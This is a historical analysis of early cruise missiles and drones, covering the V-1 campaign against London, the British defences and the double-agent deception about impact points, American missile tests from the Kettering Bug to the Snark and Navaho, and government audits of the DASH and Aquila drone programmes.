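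Three days later the regiment tried again, launching 244 V-1s at London by noon on 16 June, and 73 reached the city that day. The design can hardly have changed in three days, so the first night's fiasco was mainly a failure of supply and preparation. In this report's terms, it was a failure of integration that could be fixed quickly.

### Where ten thousand missiles went

Werrell's totals come from *The Flying-Bomb Offensive*, a table Collier compiled from British and German records. The "London region" is the wartime civil defence region, which extended well into the suburbs.

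| Phase | Launched | Observed | Destroyed by the defences | Reached the London region | Share of launches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 June – 15 July 1944 | 4,361 | 2,934 | 1,241 | 1,270 | 29.1% |
| 16 July – 5 September 1944 | 4,656 | 3,791 | 2,222 | 1,070 | 23.0% |
| 16 September 1944 – 14 January 1945 | 1,200 | 638 | 403 | 66 | 5.5% |
| 3 – 29 March 1945 | 275 | 125 | 91 | 13 | 4.7% |
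| Whole campaign | 10,492 | 7,488 | 3,957 | 2,419 | 23.1% |

The defences observed 71 per cent of the V-1s launched. Of those, 47 per cent survived the fighters, guns and balloons, and 69 per cent of the survivors reached the London region. Multiplying the three as a chain of stages gives

0.71 × 0.47 × 0.69 = 0.23

Most of the losses in the first stage were mechanical. About 2,000 V-1s crashed soon after launch, and roughly another 1,000 strayed, fell into the sea or escaped notice. The figure for the last stage slightly understates the V-1's accuracy, because the Germans aimed about 200 of the missiles at other cities.

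More V-1s were lost to the defences than to any other single cause. Without the defences, 49 per cent of launches would have reached the London region, assuming that the missiles shot down would have found it as often as the survivors did. Perfect reliability up to the English coast would have raised the share reaching it to only 32 per cent, and perfect aim after the defences to 34 per cent. But even without defences, about half the V-1s would have failed to hit a target as large as London.

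The defence improved more in the summer than the fall from 29.1 to 23.0 per cent suggests. The share of launched V-1s that flew far enough for the defences to observe rose from 67 to 81 per cent, probably because the launching crews were getting better. Over the same period, the share of observed V-1s that survived the defences fell from 58 to 41 per cent. If that share had stayed at 58 per cent, about 32 per cent of the V-1s launched in the second phase would have reached London.

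The switch to air launching was the main cause of the fall to 5.5 per cent in the autumn. After the Allied armies overran the French launching sites, the Germans released V-1s from Heinkel bombers over the North Sea at night. Only 28 per cent of those that escaped the defences reached London, against 75 per cent in the first phase. Ramp-launched V-1s had landed an average of 7.9 miles from the aiming point in July and 11.4 miles in August. In September only half of the air-launched ones came within 24 miles. Air launching also put crews back in danger, and the units that did it lost 77 aircraft from all causes.

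The last phase used a lighter V-1, with a wooden wing and a smaller warhead, that could reach London from ramps in the Netherlands. Only 125 of the 275 launched got far enough for the defences to observe them, and anti-aircraft guns destroyed about 87 of those.

The V-1 performed poorly even in German trials, where no enemy was trying to stop it. Between 18 August and 26 November 1944 testers fired 258 V-1s, counting a success if the missile landed within 30 km of its aiming point at a range of 225 km, or within 15 km at 100 km. Only 31.4 per cent succeeded. The Germans blamed at least 35 per cent of the failures on premature crashes, so up to 115 missiles kept flying and missed. The standard was very loose. Evans and Delaney, in *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)*, give the London region an area equal to a circle of 24.4 km radius. A V-1 aimed at the centre of that circle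 could land up to 5.6 km outside it and still count as a success in the longer trials.

The V-1 did worse in trials than it would have done in the campaign if there had been no defences. One possible reason is that the testers were flying experimental versions while Wachtel's crews fired a settled design. The result reverses the usual pattern, in which a weapon does well on the range and badly in combat.

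### Why the guns failed at first

The British had been preparing since the winter, and some of their forecasts were wrong too. Air Marshal Roderic Hill, who commanded the air defence, recalled in a despatch printed in The London Gazette in 1948 that the Air Ministry had expected the missiles to fly at 6,000 or 7,000 feet. They came in at 2,000 to 3,000 feet. Hill had warned that this would be the worst height for the gunners, because it was too high for light guns and too low for mobile heavy guns, which could not turn smoothly enough to follow a fast target.

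The defence also had too few guns. In February 1944 Hill and General Frederick Pile, who commanded the anti-aircraft guns, had cut the planned force from 528 heavy and 804 light guns to 288 heavy and 282 light, because the invasion of France needed the weapons and the bombing of the ski sites seemed to have reduced the danger.

In the first five weeks, to the middle of July, fighters destroyed about 32 per cent of the V-1s observed and guns only 9 per cent. Only the fastest fighters could catch a V-1, and they had about six minutes between the coast and London. Ground crews stripped off armour and paint to gain a few miles per hour. A pilot who fired from too close could be killed by the explosion, and some pilots learned to slip a wing under the V-1's wing and tip it over, which upset its gyroscope.

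The fighters and guns interfered with each other. In good weather the guns held their fire so that the fighters could operate, and in bad weather only the guns engaged. In middling weather, which is usual in Britain, a fighter could enter the gun belt south of London if it was chasing a V-1, and the gunners then had to stop firing. The aircraft moved so fast that pilots and gunners kept breaking these rules. The belt was also so close to London that some damaged V-1s still came down in the city.

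### The move to the coast

On the night of 12 July one of Hill's staff officers, Air Commodore G. H. Ambler, finished a paper arguing that all the guns should move to the south coast. The radar pioneer Sir Robert Watson-Watt arrived at headquarters the next morning, having independently reached the same conclusion. Fighters had made 883 of the 1,192 kills so far, and the new gun belt would split the area they patrolled in two. Hill nevertheless ordered the move that afternoon without consulting the Air Staff, who disapproved and told him that his reputation depended on the result. When a superior suggested trying it first on a short stretch of coast, Hill replied that half-measures would be worse than useless.

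The move involved 23,000 people and about 60,000 tons of stores and ammunition. The heavy guns were ready by dawn on 17 July and the light guns two days later. Guns and fighters now had separate areas, with the coastline as an obvious boundary, and the radar sets had a clear view over the sea. Pile's crews had originally put the sets in folds of the hills to protect them from German jamming, which never came, and the ground there had caused false echoes.

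New equipment arrived at about the same time. The American SCR-584 radar was well suited to tracking a small, fast target. It sent its readings to an electrical predictor, which calculated where to point the gun so that the shell would hit the V-1. The V-1 was ideal for this calculation because it never changed course. Brigadier J. A. E. Burls designed a portable platform that let crews mount the faster-turning static version of the heavy gun without waiting for concrete.

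The gunners also received shells with a proximity fuze, which set off the shell when it came close enough to the target. Werrell rates it about five times as effective as the time or contact fuzes used before. The fuze had a self-destroying mechanism in case the shell missed, but the British did not fully trust it over inhabited country. Moving the guns to the coast gave the gunners a better view and let them fire out to sea. Without the move, Pile might not have been able to use the proximity-fuzed shells.

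The guns shot down 17 per cent of their targets in the first week after the move and 74 per cent in the final days of the campaign from France (29 August to 1 September). Over the second phase as a whole, the share of observed V-1s shot down by fighters fell from 32 to 22 per cent, as Hill had feared, while the guns' share rose from 9 to 32 per cent. On 28 August the defences destroyed 90 of 97 V-1s, and four reached London.

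Collier calls the redeployment the largest single contribution to this victory. That is probably right, but the evidence can't cleanly separate its effect from those of the other changes. Most of the rise from 17 to 74 per cent came after the guns had moved, as more of the new radars, predictors and fuzes reached the batteries and their crews practised. The number of heavy guns in the coastal belt also grew from 412 on 19 July to 592 on 7 August.

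Antwerp helps show whether the guns still needed fighters, because the Allies defended the port with guns and balloons alone. They destroyed 64 per cent of the 2,759 V-1s that threatened it, and only 211 fell within the port complex.

The V-1's preset guidance could not be jammed like the radio-guided bombs that Allied ships had learned to counter. A British committee studied how to disrupt the V-1's radio control, but the weapon had none. However, the V-1 could not dodge, and because it was fired from fixed ramps at a fixed city, gunners knew where to wait for it. The defenders were also unusually free to rearrange themselves. Hill wrote in The London Gazette that Allied air superiority let them keep adapting "with scarcely a rap from the German bombers" less than an hour's flight away.

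Timing also helped the defenders. If the campaign had opened in December 1943 as planned, it would have had about six months before the SCR-584 began to arrive. Some historians credit Allied bombing with delaying the start by at least three months, but Collier thinks technical faults would have held Wachtel up until a few weeks before the actual date anyway. If he is right, the Germans lost their best opportunity by rushing an unfinished design into mass production, and this part of the failure was due more to engineering and integration than to the defence.

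### False reports from London

Launch crews may still be able to aim a weapon more accurately, even if it can't correct its own aim, when somebody tells them where it lands. German intelligence asked its agents in London for the times and places of V-1 explosions, but those agents were working for the British.

The intelligence officer R. V. Jones noticed that the first V-1s tended to fall short, around Dulwich in south-east London. He proposed that Britain's double agents report real craters from missiles that had flown unusually far, but give the times of missiles that had fallen short. A German officer who compared these reports with the launch times would conclude that the short missiles had flown too far, and any correction he made would shorten the range further. Aerial photographs could confirm the craters but not the times. *Double cross*, a later study of the V-2 rocket, quotes Jones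 at length.

British statisticians estimated that moving the average point of impact six miles to the south-east would prevent 12,000 casualties a month. Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for home security, objected to steering the missiles from one group of Londoners to another. The cabinet sided with him, but Churchill did not, and the deception went ahead.

The Germans believed the agents' reports. Their maps put the average impact on the aiming point at Tower Bridge, about four miles from the true position. A few V-1s carried radio transmitters whose signals suggested that the missiles were falling short, but according to a note on a captured map, the radio method must be at fault because the agents were particularly reliable. A German plot based on obituaries in London newspapers was only a mile and a half out, but the British authorities closed that source in July.

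Jones had designed the scheme to survive a check on individual craters, but regular air photographs of the whole city would have been much harder to explain away. Enough of them would have shown that most of the damage lay south of the Thames, whatever the times of the explosions. The German air force could not supply them, and Werrell concludes that this lack of reconnaissance allowed the deception to work.

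Evans and Delaney think the false reports made no significant difference to where the V-1s fell, and point out that German missile officers said they never changed their aiming points. *Double cross* reaches a similar conclusion about the V-2, whose scatter was too wide for the deception to have a measurable effect. The V-1s were already falling short before the false reports began, so the British can reasonably claim only that they discouraged the Germans from correcting an error. That still mattered, because with accurate reports Wachtel's crews could have lengthened the range by a few miles without new equipment.

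### Did it underdeliver?

The V-1 plainly fell short of what Hitler promised, but there is a respectable case that it was a good investment. It killed 6,184 civilians in Britain and seriously injured 17,981. Between 800,000 and 1.5 million people left London, and output at some factories fell markedly in the first weeks. On 18 June a single V-1 killed 121 people in the Guards' Chapel, a few hundred yards from Buckingham Palace. The same day, General Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander, gave attacks on V-weapon sites priority over everything except the urgent needs of the battle in France.

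Evans and Delaney argue that historians have judged the V-1's accuracy too harshly. Of the V-1s that hit the London region, 40 per cent fell on the County of London, the region's densely populated core, which made up only 16 per cent of its area. Missiles aimed at a huge city don't need to be precise to do great damage, and the V-1 was accurate enough for its purpose.

The V-1 had a larger effect by diverting Allied bombers than by direct damage. Collier puts the bombs dropped on flying-bomb targets at nearly 98,000 tons, more than forty times the weight of explosive that V-1s had delivered to London by early September. Much of that tonnage was wasted. Between mid-June and mid-August alone, bombers aimed over 26,000 tons at launching sites with little effect on the rate of fire, though attacks on the storage depots worked better.

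A wartime British study tried to put all this on one scale. Taking Germany's spending on the V-1 as 1, it estimated what the campaign had cost the Allies:

| Allied cost | Relative to German spending |
| --- | --- |
| Damage and lost production | 1.46 |
| Bombing of V-1 targets | 1.88 |
| Fighter interception | 0.30 |
| Guns, balloons and other static defences | 0.16 |
| Total | 3.80 |

Werrell thinks that counting the defence of Continental cities and the full German cost would lower the ratio only to about 3 to 1. Few weapons of the period did as well. But half of the total is the cost of bombing, which the Allies chose to do and largely did badly, and without it the ratio is 1.92 to 1.

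The German cost estimate is also uncertain. Wartime estimates of the labour needed to build one V-1, including the British study's, ranged from 800 to 1,150 hours. A postwar American survey estimated more than 7,000 hours for the thousandth missile and 3,500 for the ten-thousandth. If the American survey is right and labour made up most of the cost, the V-1's advantage largely disappears.

Even a ratio of 3 to 1 would not show that Germany spent its money well, because the Allies could afford the exchange and Germany couldn't. Werrell argues that Germany would have gained much more by putting the same resources into jet aircraft, anti-aircraft rockets or proximity fuzes, any of which might have helped against the bombers that were wrecking its industry. He makes a strong case that these were higher priorities, but the switch may not have been practical. By his own account the V-1 was cheap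 and used no critical materials, and it needed no pilots. Cancelling it would have freed labour and factory space, but not necessarily the materials and pilots that jet fighters required.

This criticism applies much more strongly to the V-2, which cost more than the V-1 by all the authoritative estimates and killed fewer than half as many people in Britain. The V-1 may have been the best means of hurting London that Germany could still afford in 1944, but it was a poor way to defend Germany and would have remained so even with a better compass or engine.

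## Flight tests of early cruise missiles, 1918 to 1961

In German trials in late 1944, the V-1 failed more than two-thirds of the time, even though nobody was shooting at it. American tests between 1918 and 1961 had similar results. When a missile crashed off Florida in peacetime, either a part had broken, its navigation had failed, or its makers had not got the parts to work together, because there was no enemy gunfire or jamming.

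### The Kettering Bug

Charles Kettering's team built the Bug to be cheap. Muslin and brown wrapping paper covered the frame, and an engineer from a player-piano company worked on the pneumatic controls. Werrell writes that a small propeller in the airstream drove a cash-register counter to measure the distance flown, but Keane and Carr write that the mechanism counted engine turns.

The Army launched the Bug from a four-wheeled dolly on a track. After failed launches in September 1918 and on 1 October, one flew for nine seconds on 2 October. The 45-minute flight in circles that led General Squier to compare the weapon with gunpowder took place on 4 October. When a farmer found the wreck, the officer in charge, Bion Arnold, protected the secret by pointing to Henry Arnold, a young airman and future general, and saying that he had been the pilot.

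| Test site | Attempts | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dayton, Ohio, 1918 | 6 | 2 |
| Amityville, New York, from December 1918 | 4 | 1 |
| Carlstrom Field, Florida, 1919 | 14 | 4 |
| Total | 24 | 7 (29%) |

The higher total of 8 successes in 36 attempts covers both the Bug and the Navy's flying bomb, which succeeded in one of its 12 launches.

The standard for success was low. Werrell apparently counts the flight in circles as a success, along with one of 500 yards. Three of the four successful flights in Florida covered two miles or less, and in the fourth the Bug flew 16 miles before engine trouble brought it down. These results show that a Bug could sometimes fly, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it could hit a town.

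By December 1918 the Bug had succeeded two or three times. That month Squier, Kettering, Bion Arnold and Orville Wright, who had helped design the airframe, briefed the Secretary of War. He was to tell President Wilson, who might then propose at the Versailles peace conference that governments ban or limit the weapon.

No single repair would have made the Bug reliable. Five of the 14 Bugs tested in Florida crashed at launch or just after, and only four of the other nine succeeded. If all 14 had launched properly and succeeded at that same rate, the success rate would still have been only 44 per cent. Werrell also blames poor aerodynamics, engines and guidance. These faults were harder to find because the Bug was built cheaply for a single trip. Most tests destroyed the machine, and the wreckage seldom showed why it had crashed. In his report, the officer who ran the Florida tests recommended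 a catapult, better engines and larger gyroscopes, but avoided mentioning that ten of the 14 attempts had failed.

### The General Motors A-1

Kettering tried again twenty years later, as head of research at General Motors. In August 1938 the Army Air Corps wanted a flying bomb with a range of 20 to 30 miles for $300 to $800, and its specification the next month required the bomb to hit a two-square-mile target from 20 miles away. By January 1940 the maximum range had grown to 100 miles and the target had shrunk to a circle half a mile across, about a tenth of the earlier area. This was an early case of requirements creep, in which new demands are added to a system during its development.

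The result was the A-1, a single-winged aircraft with a 200-horsepower engine, designed to carry 500 pounds of bombs for 400 miles at 200 mph. Werrell records these attempts:

| Date | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| 15 November 1941 | Crashed immediately |
| 5 December 1941 | Flew 2½ minutes |
| 7 December 1941 | Flew 10 minutes |
| 8 December 1941 | Flew 1 hour 35 minutes |
| 10 March 1942 | Crashed |
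| 19 March 1942 | Flew 1 hour 57 minutes |
| 2 April 1942 | Flew 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 17 July 1942 | Flew 2 minutes |
| 25 September 1942 | Wrecked while taxiing |
| 30 September 1942 | Crashed on take-off |
| 24 May 1943 | Flew 1 hour 35 minutes |
| 27 May 1943 | Flew 1 hour 20 minutes |

Five of the twelve stayed up for more than an hour, long enough to cover well over 200 miles at the design speed. The engine and airframe were therefore sometimes adequate, but steering was a more persistent problem. After the 1941 flights, the Army judged both the preset and the radio controls unsatisfactory. General Motors removed the preset controls and added altitude control, but in the spring of 1942 the testers complained of particularly poor directional control. They reported ineffective control again after the last two flights.

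Better steering alone would probably not have saved the A-1, which also lacked a convincing role. According to a report of August 1943, finishing it would take an estimated 18 more months and $700,000, and even then a weapon carrying only 500 pounds would probably not be worth having. Some Army aviators also disliked having to send a control aircraft with it. The Army cancelled the project that autumn.

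### How a small heading error grows

Even with better steering, a missile that held a slightly wrong course would miss by more the further it flew. If it flies a distance *D* with a constant heading error of θ, it ends up to one side of its target by

miss = *D* × tan θ

A missile that flies one degree off course will miss by 2.6 miles after 150 miles, about as far as a V-1 could fly. After 5,000 miles, allowing for the earth's curvature, it will miss by about 66 miles, which is too far to be useful against a city.

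In October 1927 a British pilotless aircraft called the Larynx flew 112 miles and landed five miles from its target. The next year two more flew about 50 miles each and missed by 1.6 and 4.5 miles. If the misses were entirely sideways, the heading errors were about two to five degrees. The Royal Air Force concluded that accuracy depended on knowing the weather along the route, and that beyond 100 miles the Larynx could be aimed only at large areas. Its engine also kept failing. On a 200-mile course in Iraq in 1929, three Larynxes came down after 27, 60 and 32 miles.

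### The Snark

In August 1945 the Army Air Forces asked for a missile that could fly 5,000 miles at 600 mph. The aircraft maker Northrop offered the Snark, a jet-powered missile that looked like a fighter without a tailplane. When budget cuts removed the Snark from the programme at the end of 1946, Jack Northrop, the company's president, lobbied the head of the air arm. He promised to develop the missile in two and a half years and sell it for $80,000 apiece if the government bought 5,000. The Air Force restored the Snark to the programme in 1947, and it became operational in 1961.

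Jack Northrop expected guidance to take 60 per cent of the work on the Snark. No ground station could steer a missile across an ocean, so the Snark had to find its own position. It carried an inertial system, which measures the missile's accelerations and adds them up to calculate how far it has travelled. Gyroscopes keep the measuring platform level. If a gyroscope drifts, the platform tilts, and the system registers part of the pull of gravity as acceleration. Each degree of tilt throws the calculated position off by about 69 miles, one degree of the earth's circumference.

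Werrell gives the typical drift of inertial systems in 1958 as about 0.03 degrees an hour, or roughly two miles of error for every hour of flight. A Snark needed ten or eleven hours to reach a target 5,000 to 6,000 miles away, so without correction it would have missed by a little over 20 miles.

Northrop's remedy was a star tracker. The direction in which a star appears depends on the time and the observer's position. The guidance system could calculate where a chosen star should appear, compare that with where the tracker found it, and correct for the difference. According to the museum site Google Arts & Culture, the inertial system guided the launch alone, the tracker locked on to a star once the missile reached cruising height, and the inertial system took over again for the final dive.

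Northrop first tested the tracker in daylight, on the ground, in January 1948. Between 1953 and 1958, bombers carried the equipment, which weighed almost a ton, on 196 test flights. Werrell concludes that it worked, but not for very long. Northrop claimed a circular error probable (CEP) of 1.6 miles, meaning that half the missiles would land within that distance of the target.

In June 1950 the Air Force made the task harder by adding a supersonic dash at the end of the flight, raising the payload to 7,000 pounds, and asking for a CEP of 1,500 feet after more than 6,300 miles. If heading were the only source of error, the missile would have had to hold its course to within about three thousandths of a degree. Northrop had to design a larger missile, which added 38 months to the programme. By mid-1954 the Air Force had relaxed the CEP to 8,000 feet.

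The first five launches of the enlarged Snark, beginning in August 1953, all failed. So many missiles came down off Cape Canaveral that people joked about "Snark infested waters". By 1955 it was also clear that the control surfaces could not steer the missile in its dive, so Northrop redesigned the nose to separate near the target and fall like a bomb.

*The Day They Lost the Snark* (Anderson 2004, Air & Space Forces Magazine) describes a Snark missile launched on 5 December 1956 to fly to the area around Puerto Rico and back. It drifted eight miles to the right for every 100 it flew, a heading error of about 4.6 degrees, and then stopped responding to commands. A farmer found it in Brazil in 1982.

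### How far the Snark missed

Werrell reports that the Snark's CEP averaged 20 miles on flights of up to 2,100 miles, but the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* gives that figure for flights of more than 2,100 miles. Between June 1958 and May 1959 the Air Force made seven full-range flights towards Ascension Island in the South Atlantic. Only one missile reached the target area, and it landed almost five miles from the aiming point. An earlier full-range test had revealed that maps put Ascension in the wrong place, so even a missile with perfect navigation would have missed.

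The Snark's reputation rests on such figures, but Werrell's list of launches contains better results. Five consecutive launches of the N-69E, the prototype for the operational version, reached the Ascension area between 31 October 1957 and 8 March 1958, before an operational squadron first launched the missile in June 1958. Air Force crews did worse. Of their first seven launches, two reached the drop zone and one landed within four miles of the aiming point. The difference could be chance, since five good flights are easy to find among more than a hundred. It could also mean that the missile worked only when its makers were present, which would be a failure of integration.

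Werrell also writes that only one of the last ten Snarks flew the planned distance. That figure probably comes from an Air Force evaluation of December 1959, because his list shows at least four of the 11 launches in 1960 reaching Ascension. *SM-62 Snark*, by the research institute CSIS, applies the figure to the last ten tests before deployment, which fits better. It gives a final CEP of five miles, just inside the requirement of 5.6 miles. That is better than the earlier tests showed, but plausible given the improvement in 1960.

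A success rate of four in 11 was still poor for a weapon on alert. Guidance and control accounted for about half of the test failures, and scattered faults caused the rest. If the same split held in 1960, fixing every guidance and control failure would have raised the rate to seven or eight in 11. Sensing and control were therefore probably the biggest single weakness, but about a third of the missiles would still have failed because of ordinary faults.

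### A short career

Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American nuclear bombers and was to operate the Snark, had doubted the missile since 1951. It would sit unprotected at fixed sites, and it could not evade or fight off attackers in flight. Many people in SAC were bomber pilots with their own reasons to dislike a pilotless bomber, but the test results confirmed their doubts about its reliability. Supporters replied that a Snark might cost as little as a twentieth as much as a B-52 bomber.

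In November 1959 the Strategic Air Command recommended cancelling the Snark. Air Force headquarters refused, and the first missile went on alert at Presque Isle, Maine, in March 1960. According to Landis's *Looking Back*, the wing there reached full operational capability in February 1961, and a month later President Kennedy called the Snark "obsolete and of marginal military value". The Air Force disbanded the wing on 25 June.

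### The Navaho

North American Aviation's Navaho was designed to fly 5,500 miles at about three times the speed of sound. It used ramjets, which have no compressor and work only when the missile is already moving fast, so a large rocket booster had to lift it vertically and bring it up to speed. The company first flew a smaller turbojet test vehicle, the X-10, which reached Mach 2.05, a record for a turbojet aircraft, and showed that the basic shape worked.

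The full Navaho missile arrived 27 months late. Its first flight, in November 1956, lasted 26 seconds. Ten more launch attempts failed before another missile left the pad on 22 March 1957 and flew for 4 minutes 39 seconds. The next fell back and exploded. On 26 June the ramjets failed, and the flight lasted 4 minutes 29 seconds. The Air Force cancelled the programme early in July but allowed a few more launches. One missile completed a third of a planned 1,500-mile flight, and the longest flight lasted 42 minutes. Werrell puts the government's spending at over $700 million and the total flight time at less than an hour and a half.

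The Navaho never flew far enough to show whether its guidance would have been good enough. The airframe caused the least trouble and the ramjets and auxiliary power unit the most. North American was developing the ramjets and power unit alongside new alloys, a new guidance system and the booster. Landis blames the amount of new technology in one system. A fault in any one part could end a flight before engineers learned anything about the others.

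### Matador and Regulus

Shorter-range missiles did better, partly because less could go wrong on a shorter flight. The Air Force's Matador could fly 620 miles, but an operator on the ground had to track it by radar and steer it by radio, which limited guidance to about 250 miles. A later version found its own position from a network of ground transmitters, but that system still needed a clear line of sight, and an enemy could jam it.

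The Air Force launched 74 of the later version on the Atlantic range between 1957 and 1960. It calculated a reliability of 71 per cent and a CEP of 2,700 feet, or 1,600 feet when instructors fired the missiles. If the CEP covers only missiles that completed the flight, about 36 per cent of launches would have landed within 2,700 feet. This performance was tolerable because the missile carried a nuclear warhead.

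Guidance systems that did not rely on a radio link had other limitations. According to *Early US Cruise Missiles* (Goebel, 2024), the first version of the Mace, an enlarged Matador, compared the radar picture of the ground below with a map stored on film. It had to fly low, which shortened its range, and radar maps of the route were hard to make before reconnaissance satellites. The next version used inertial guidance, which needed an exactly known starting point, so crews usually fired it from a fixed shelter instead of a mobile launcher.

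The Navy's Regulus entered service in 1955. A submarine had to surface to launch it, and at first two more submarines had to guide it towards the target, though a later system needed only one. Cruisers could also launch it, but they could not hand over control to a submarine nearer the target. Aircraft carriers sent a plane to guide it, but the plane lacked the necessary speed and range. These problems came from integrating the missile with the vessels and aircraft that launched and guided it, so a better engine would not have solved them.

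Werrell thinks the Regulus's guidance was not much better than the V-1's, and that its main advances were reliability and a nuclear warhead. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, later head of the Navy, called the missile's withdrawal in 1964 the "single worst decision about weapons" of his years in service. Both could be right if a missile with a multi-megaton warhead did not need to be very accurate.

### Did ballistic missiles simply overtake them?

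A ballistic missile uses rockets to climb into space and then coasts to its target. It takes about half an hour to travel the distance a Snark covered in ten hours, and nothing in the 1950s could shoot it down. The short flight also gives guidance errors less time to grow. At the drift rate of 1958, half an hour produces an error of about one mile, compared with more than 20 miles for an uncorrected Snark.

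In the 1940s it was less obvious that ballistic missiles were a better choice than winged ones. A history of these missiles in Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that a ballistic warhead fired 5,000 miles might then have landed 75 miles from its target, and that atomic bombs weighed five tons. The Air Force therefore favored winged missiles. By Werrell's figures, the Snark and Navaho received $450 million between fiscal years 1951 and 1954, while the Atlas, the first American intercontinental ballistic missile, received $26 million. Then weapon designers found that they could build a hydrogen bomb weighing as little as 1,500 pounds. This lighter warhead needed a much smaller rocket, and because it was more powerful, it did not have to land as close to its target.

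The Atlas made its first successful flight on 17 December 1957, six weeks after the Snark first reached Ascension. It went on alert in October 1959, five months before the Snark.

The Navy cancelled Regulus II, the supersonic successor to Regulus, in December 1958, more because other weapons had overtaken it than because of any technical failure. In 48 tests of a recoverable version, 30 succeeded, 14 partly succeeded and four failed. But each missile cost $1 million, budgets were tight, and the Navy had more attractive ways to deliver nuclear weapons, including the Polaris ballistic missile, which it was developing for submarines.

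Competition from ballistic missiles only partly explains the Snark's failure. The original plan was to have it in operation by October 1953, six years before the Atlas. It faced that competition because it was late, largely due to its own failures and the Air Force's changing demands. Kennedy's reasons for scrapping it included its low reliability and exposed launch sites as well as the comparison with ballistic missiles. Even if it had been on time, a Snark with the same faults would have had to compete with bombers, which were accurate and could be recalled.

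The rise of ballistic missiles is a weaker explanation for the Navaho's failure. The Air Force cancelled it in July 1957, before the Atlas ballistic missile had made a successful flight. Competition for money mattered, but the Navaho had flown for under ten minutes in four launches. Matador and Mace served in Europe until 1969, when the Army's Pershing ballistic missile took over their role, and being replaced after some 15 years is hardly a failure. The Bug and the A-1 came too early for the explanation to apply.

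### What engineers salvaged

The Navaho contributed the most to later projects. Its inertial navigation system guided the submarine Nautilus under the ice at the North Pole and went into the Navy's Vigilante bomber and the Hound Dog, a missile that B-52s carried from 1960. Landis adds that its metallurgy and its layout, with small control surfaces near the nose, influenced the XB-70 bomber. The failed Navaho programme also helped to pay for the development of its ballistic rival, the Atlas. According to another article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, engineers had brought the Atlas's rocket engines almost to their final form under programmes such as the Navaho.

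The Snark's stellar and inertial navigation also had later uses. Cruise missiles became accurate by a different method in the 1970s, when the Tomahawk began correcting its inertial system using the height of the ground below. By 1970 engineers had cut the drift of inertial systems from 0.03 to about 0.005 degrees an hour, and their weight from some 300 pounds to 29.

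## Audits of unmanned aircraft programmes, from DASH to Replicator

Historians can reconstruct much of what went wrong with the Snark from a list of launches and impact points, but such a list rarely shows who set the requirements, whether soldiers could repair the machine without the manufacturer's help, or who decided which breakdowns counted as failures. Auditors investigate these questions. Most public audits of American drones come from the General Accounting Office (GAO, renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004), which examines federal spending for Congress. Its staff can attend tests, read contracts and compare cost estimates from year to year.

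Members of Congress tend to ask GAO to audit programmes that already look troubled, so bad audits don't show how often programmes fail. Most of the aircraft GAO examined carried cameras instead of weapons. They still matter to the history of remote-controlled weapons, because an operator who directs artillery through a drone's camera, like the operator of an armed drone, has to find the target and keep the data link working.

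### DASH

By 1955 an American destroyer's sonar could detect a submarine 8,000 yards away. The ship's wartime weapons had reached only about 200 yards, so it had to sail into danger to use them, according to *Innovation From the Sea*, Marzluff's (2016) thesis on the US Navy's drone policy. The Navy was developing ASROC, a rocket that carried a torpedo or a nuclear depth charge, but *Gyrodyne DSN/QH-50 DASH* reports that a new sonar was expected to detect submarines well beyond the rocket's range. A helicopter could cover the gap, but a full-size one did not fit on the old destroyers that the Navy was bringing back into service, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

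In April 1958 the Navy gave Gyrodyne a contract to turn a small one-man helicopter into DASH, the Drone Anti-Submarine Helicopter. An officer inside a destroyer would fly it out and drop two torpedoes or a nuclear depth charge, while the ship stayed beyond the range of the submarine's torpedoes. DASH made its first unmanned landing on a ship at sea in July 1960, and the Navy bought 746 of them.

Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Chief of Naval Operations, wanted DASH ready for the more than 100 destroyers he was modernising. To save time, the Navy used a 1940s control system designed for target drones, and was reluctant to upgrade it. According to Marzluff, GAO's *Adverse Effects Of Producing Drone Anti-Submarine Helicopters Before Completion Of Development* (1970) found that the Navy had squeezed a seven-year development into three, and it advised against developing and producing a military system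 at the same time in future.

The old controls were inadequate for conditions at sea, and the Navy lost drones at a high rate from 1963 to 1969. It investigated each crash as an aviation accident, so destroyer captains became reluctant to fly DASH. Crews then got less practice, which led to more crashes. In 1964 Admiral Thomas Moorer, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, asked for a permanent training staff. Admiral David McDonald, the Chief of Naval Operations, agreed, but instead of moving people from elsewhere in the Navy, he asked Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, for extra posts and did not get them. In December 1966 McNamara also refused $31 million to rehabilitate the drones, citing high losses and disappointing performance. The Navy took DASH off its ships in 1971 and put the resources into ASROC.

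At least one officer thought the Navy was giving up too early. In *How The Navy Failed DASH*, a letter that the manufacturer's heirs have published, Anderson (1970) urged the Chief of Naval Operations to consider other uses for the drone. Ships off Vietnam had already used it for reconnaissance. The heirs blame underfunding, and McNamara's refusals partly support this. But DASH was already crashing before he refused anything, with a control system that the Navy had chosen. A sturdier system might well have prevented the cycle of crashes and lost practice. DASH's failure was mainly one of integration, which Burke's timetable had made likely.

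### Aquila: how a scout became a targeting system

In the 1970s defence officials expected drones to carry out dangerous and politically sensitive missions more cheaply than crewed aircraft. GAO's *Status of the Remotely Piloted Aircraft Programs* (1977) put planned spending at about $700 million over five years, mainly on two Air Force projects and the Army's Aquila. GAO also reported that design problems were already delaying the Aquila and raising its cost. The Army began full-scale development in 1979 anyway, expecting it to take 43 months and cost $123 million.

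The Aquila was originally meant to be a propeller-driven aircraft, light enough for four soldiers to carry, that showed commanders enemy forces beyond their line of sight. *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Rodrigues, 1997), testimony to Congress by GAO's director for defence acquisition, lists what the Army came to expect of it. The aircraft had to fly by autopilot, find and identify individual targets by day or night, and point a laser at them to guide Copperhead artillery shells. It also had to correct the fire of ordinary guns and survive Soviet air defences.

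These demands conflicted. To survive, the Aquila needed a secure data link that the enemy could not easily jam, but the link degraded the video that operators used to search for hidden tanks. All the equipment also had to fit inside a very small aircraft.

Rodrigues blames requirements creep, at least in part. Two years later, GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (1999) instead emphasised that the Army's 1979 plans already included the jam-resistant link, the navigation system and an infrared sensor with a laser designator, none of which existed yet. If so, the Army had committed to something much harder than a simple scout from the start of full-scale development, and creep explains only what was added later. GAO's reports disagree on which items those were, since *Aquila Remotely Piloted Vehicle* (1987) lists the addition of the infrared sensor among the causes of rising costs.

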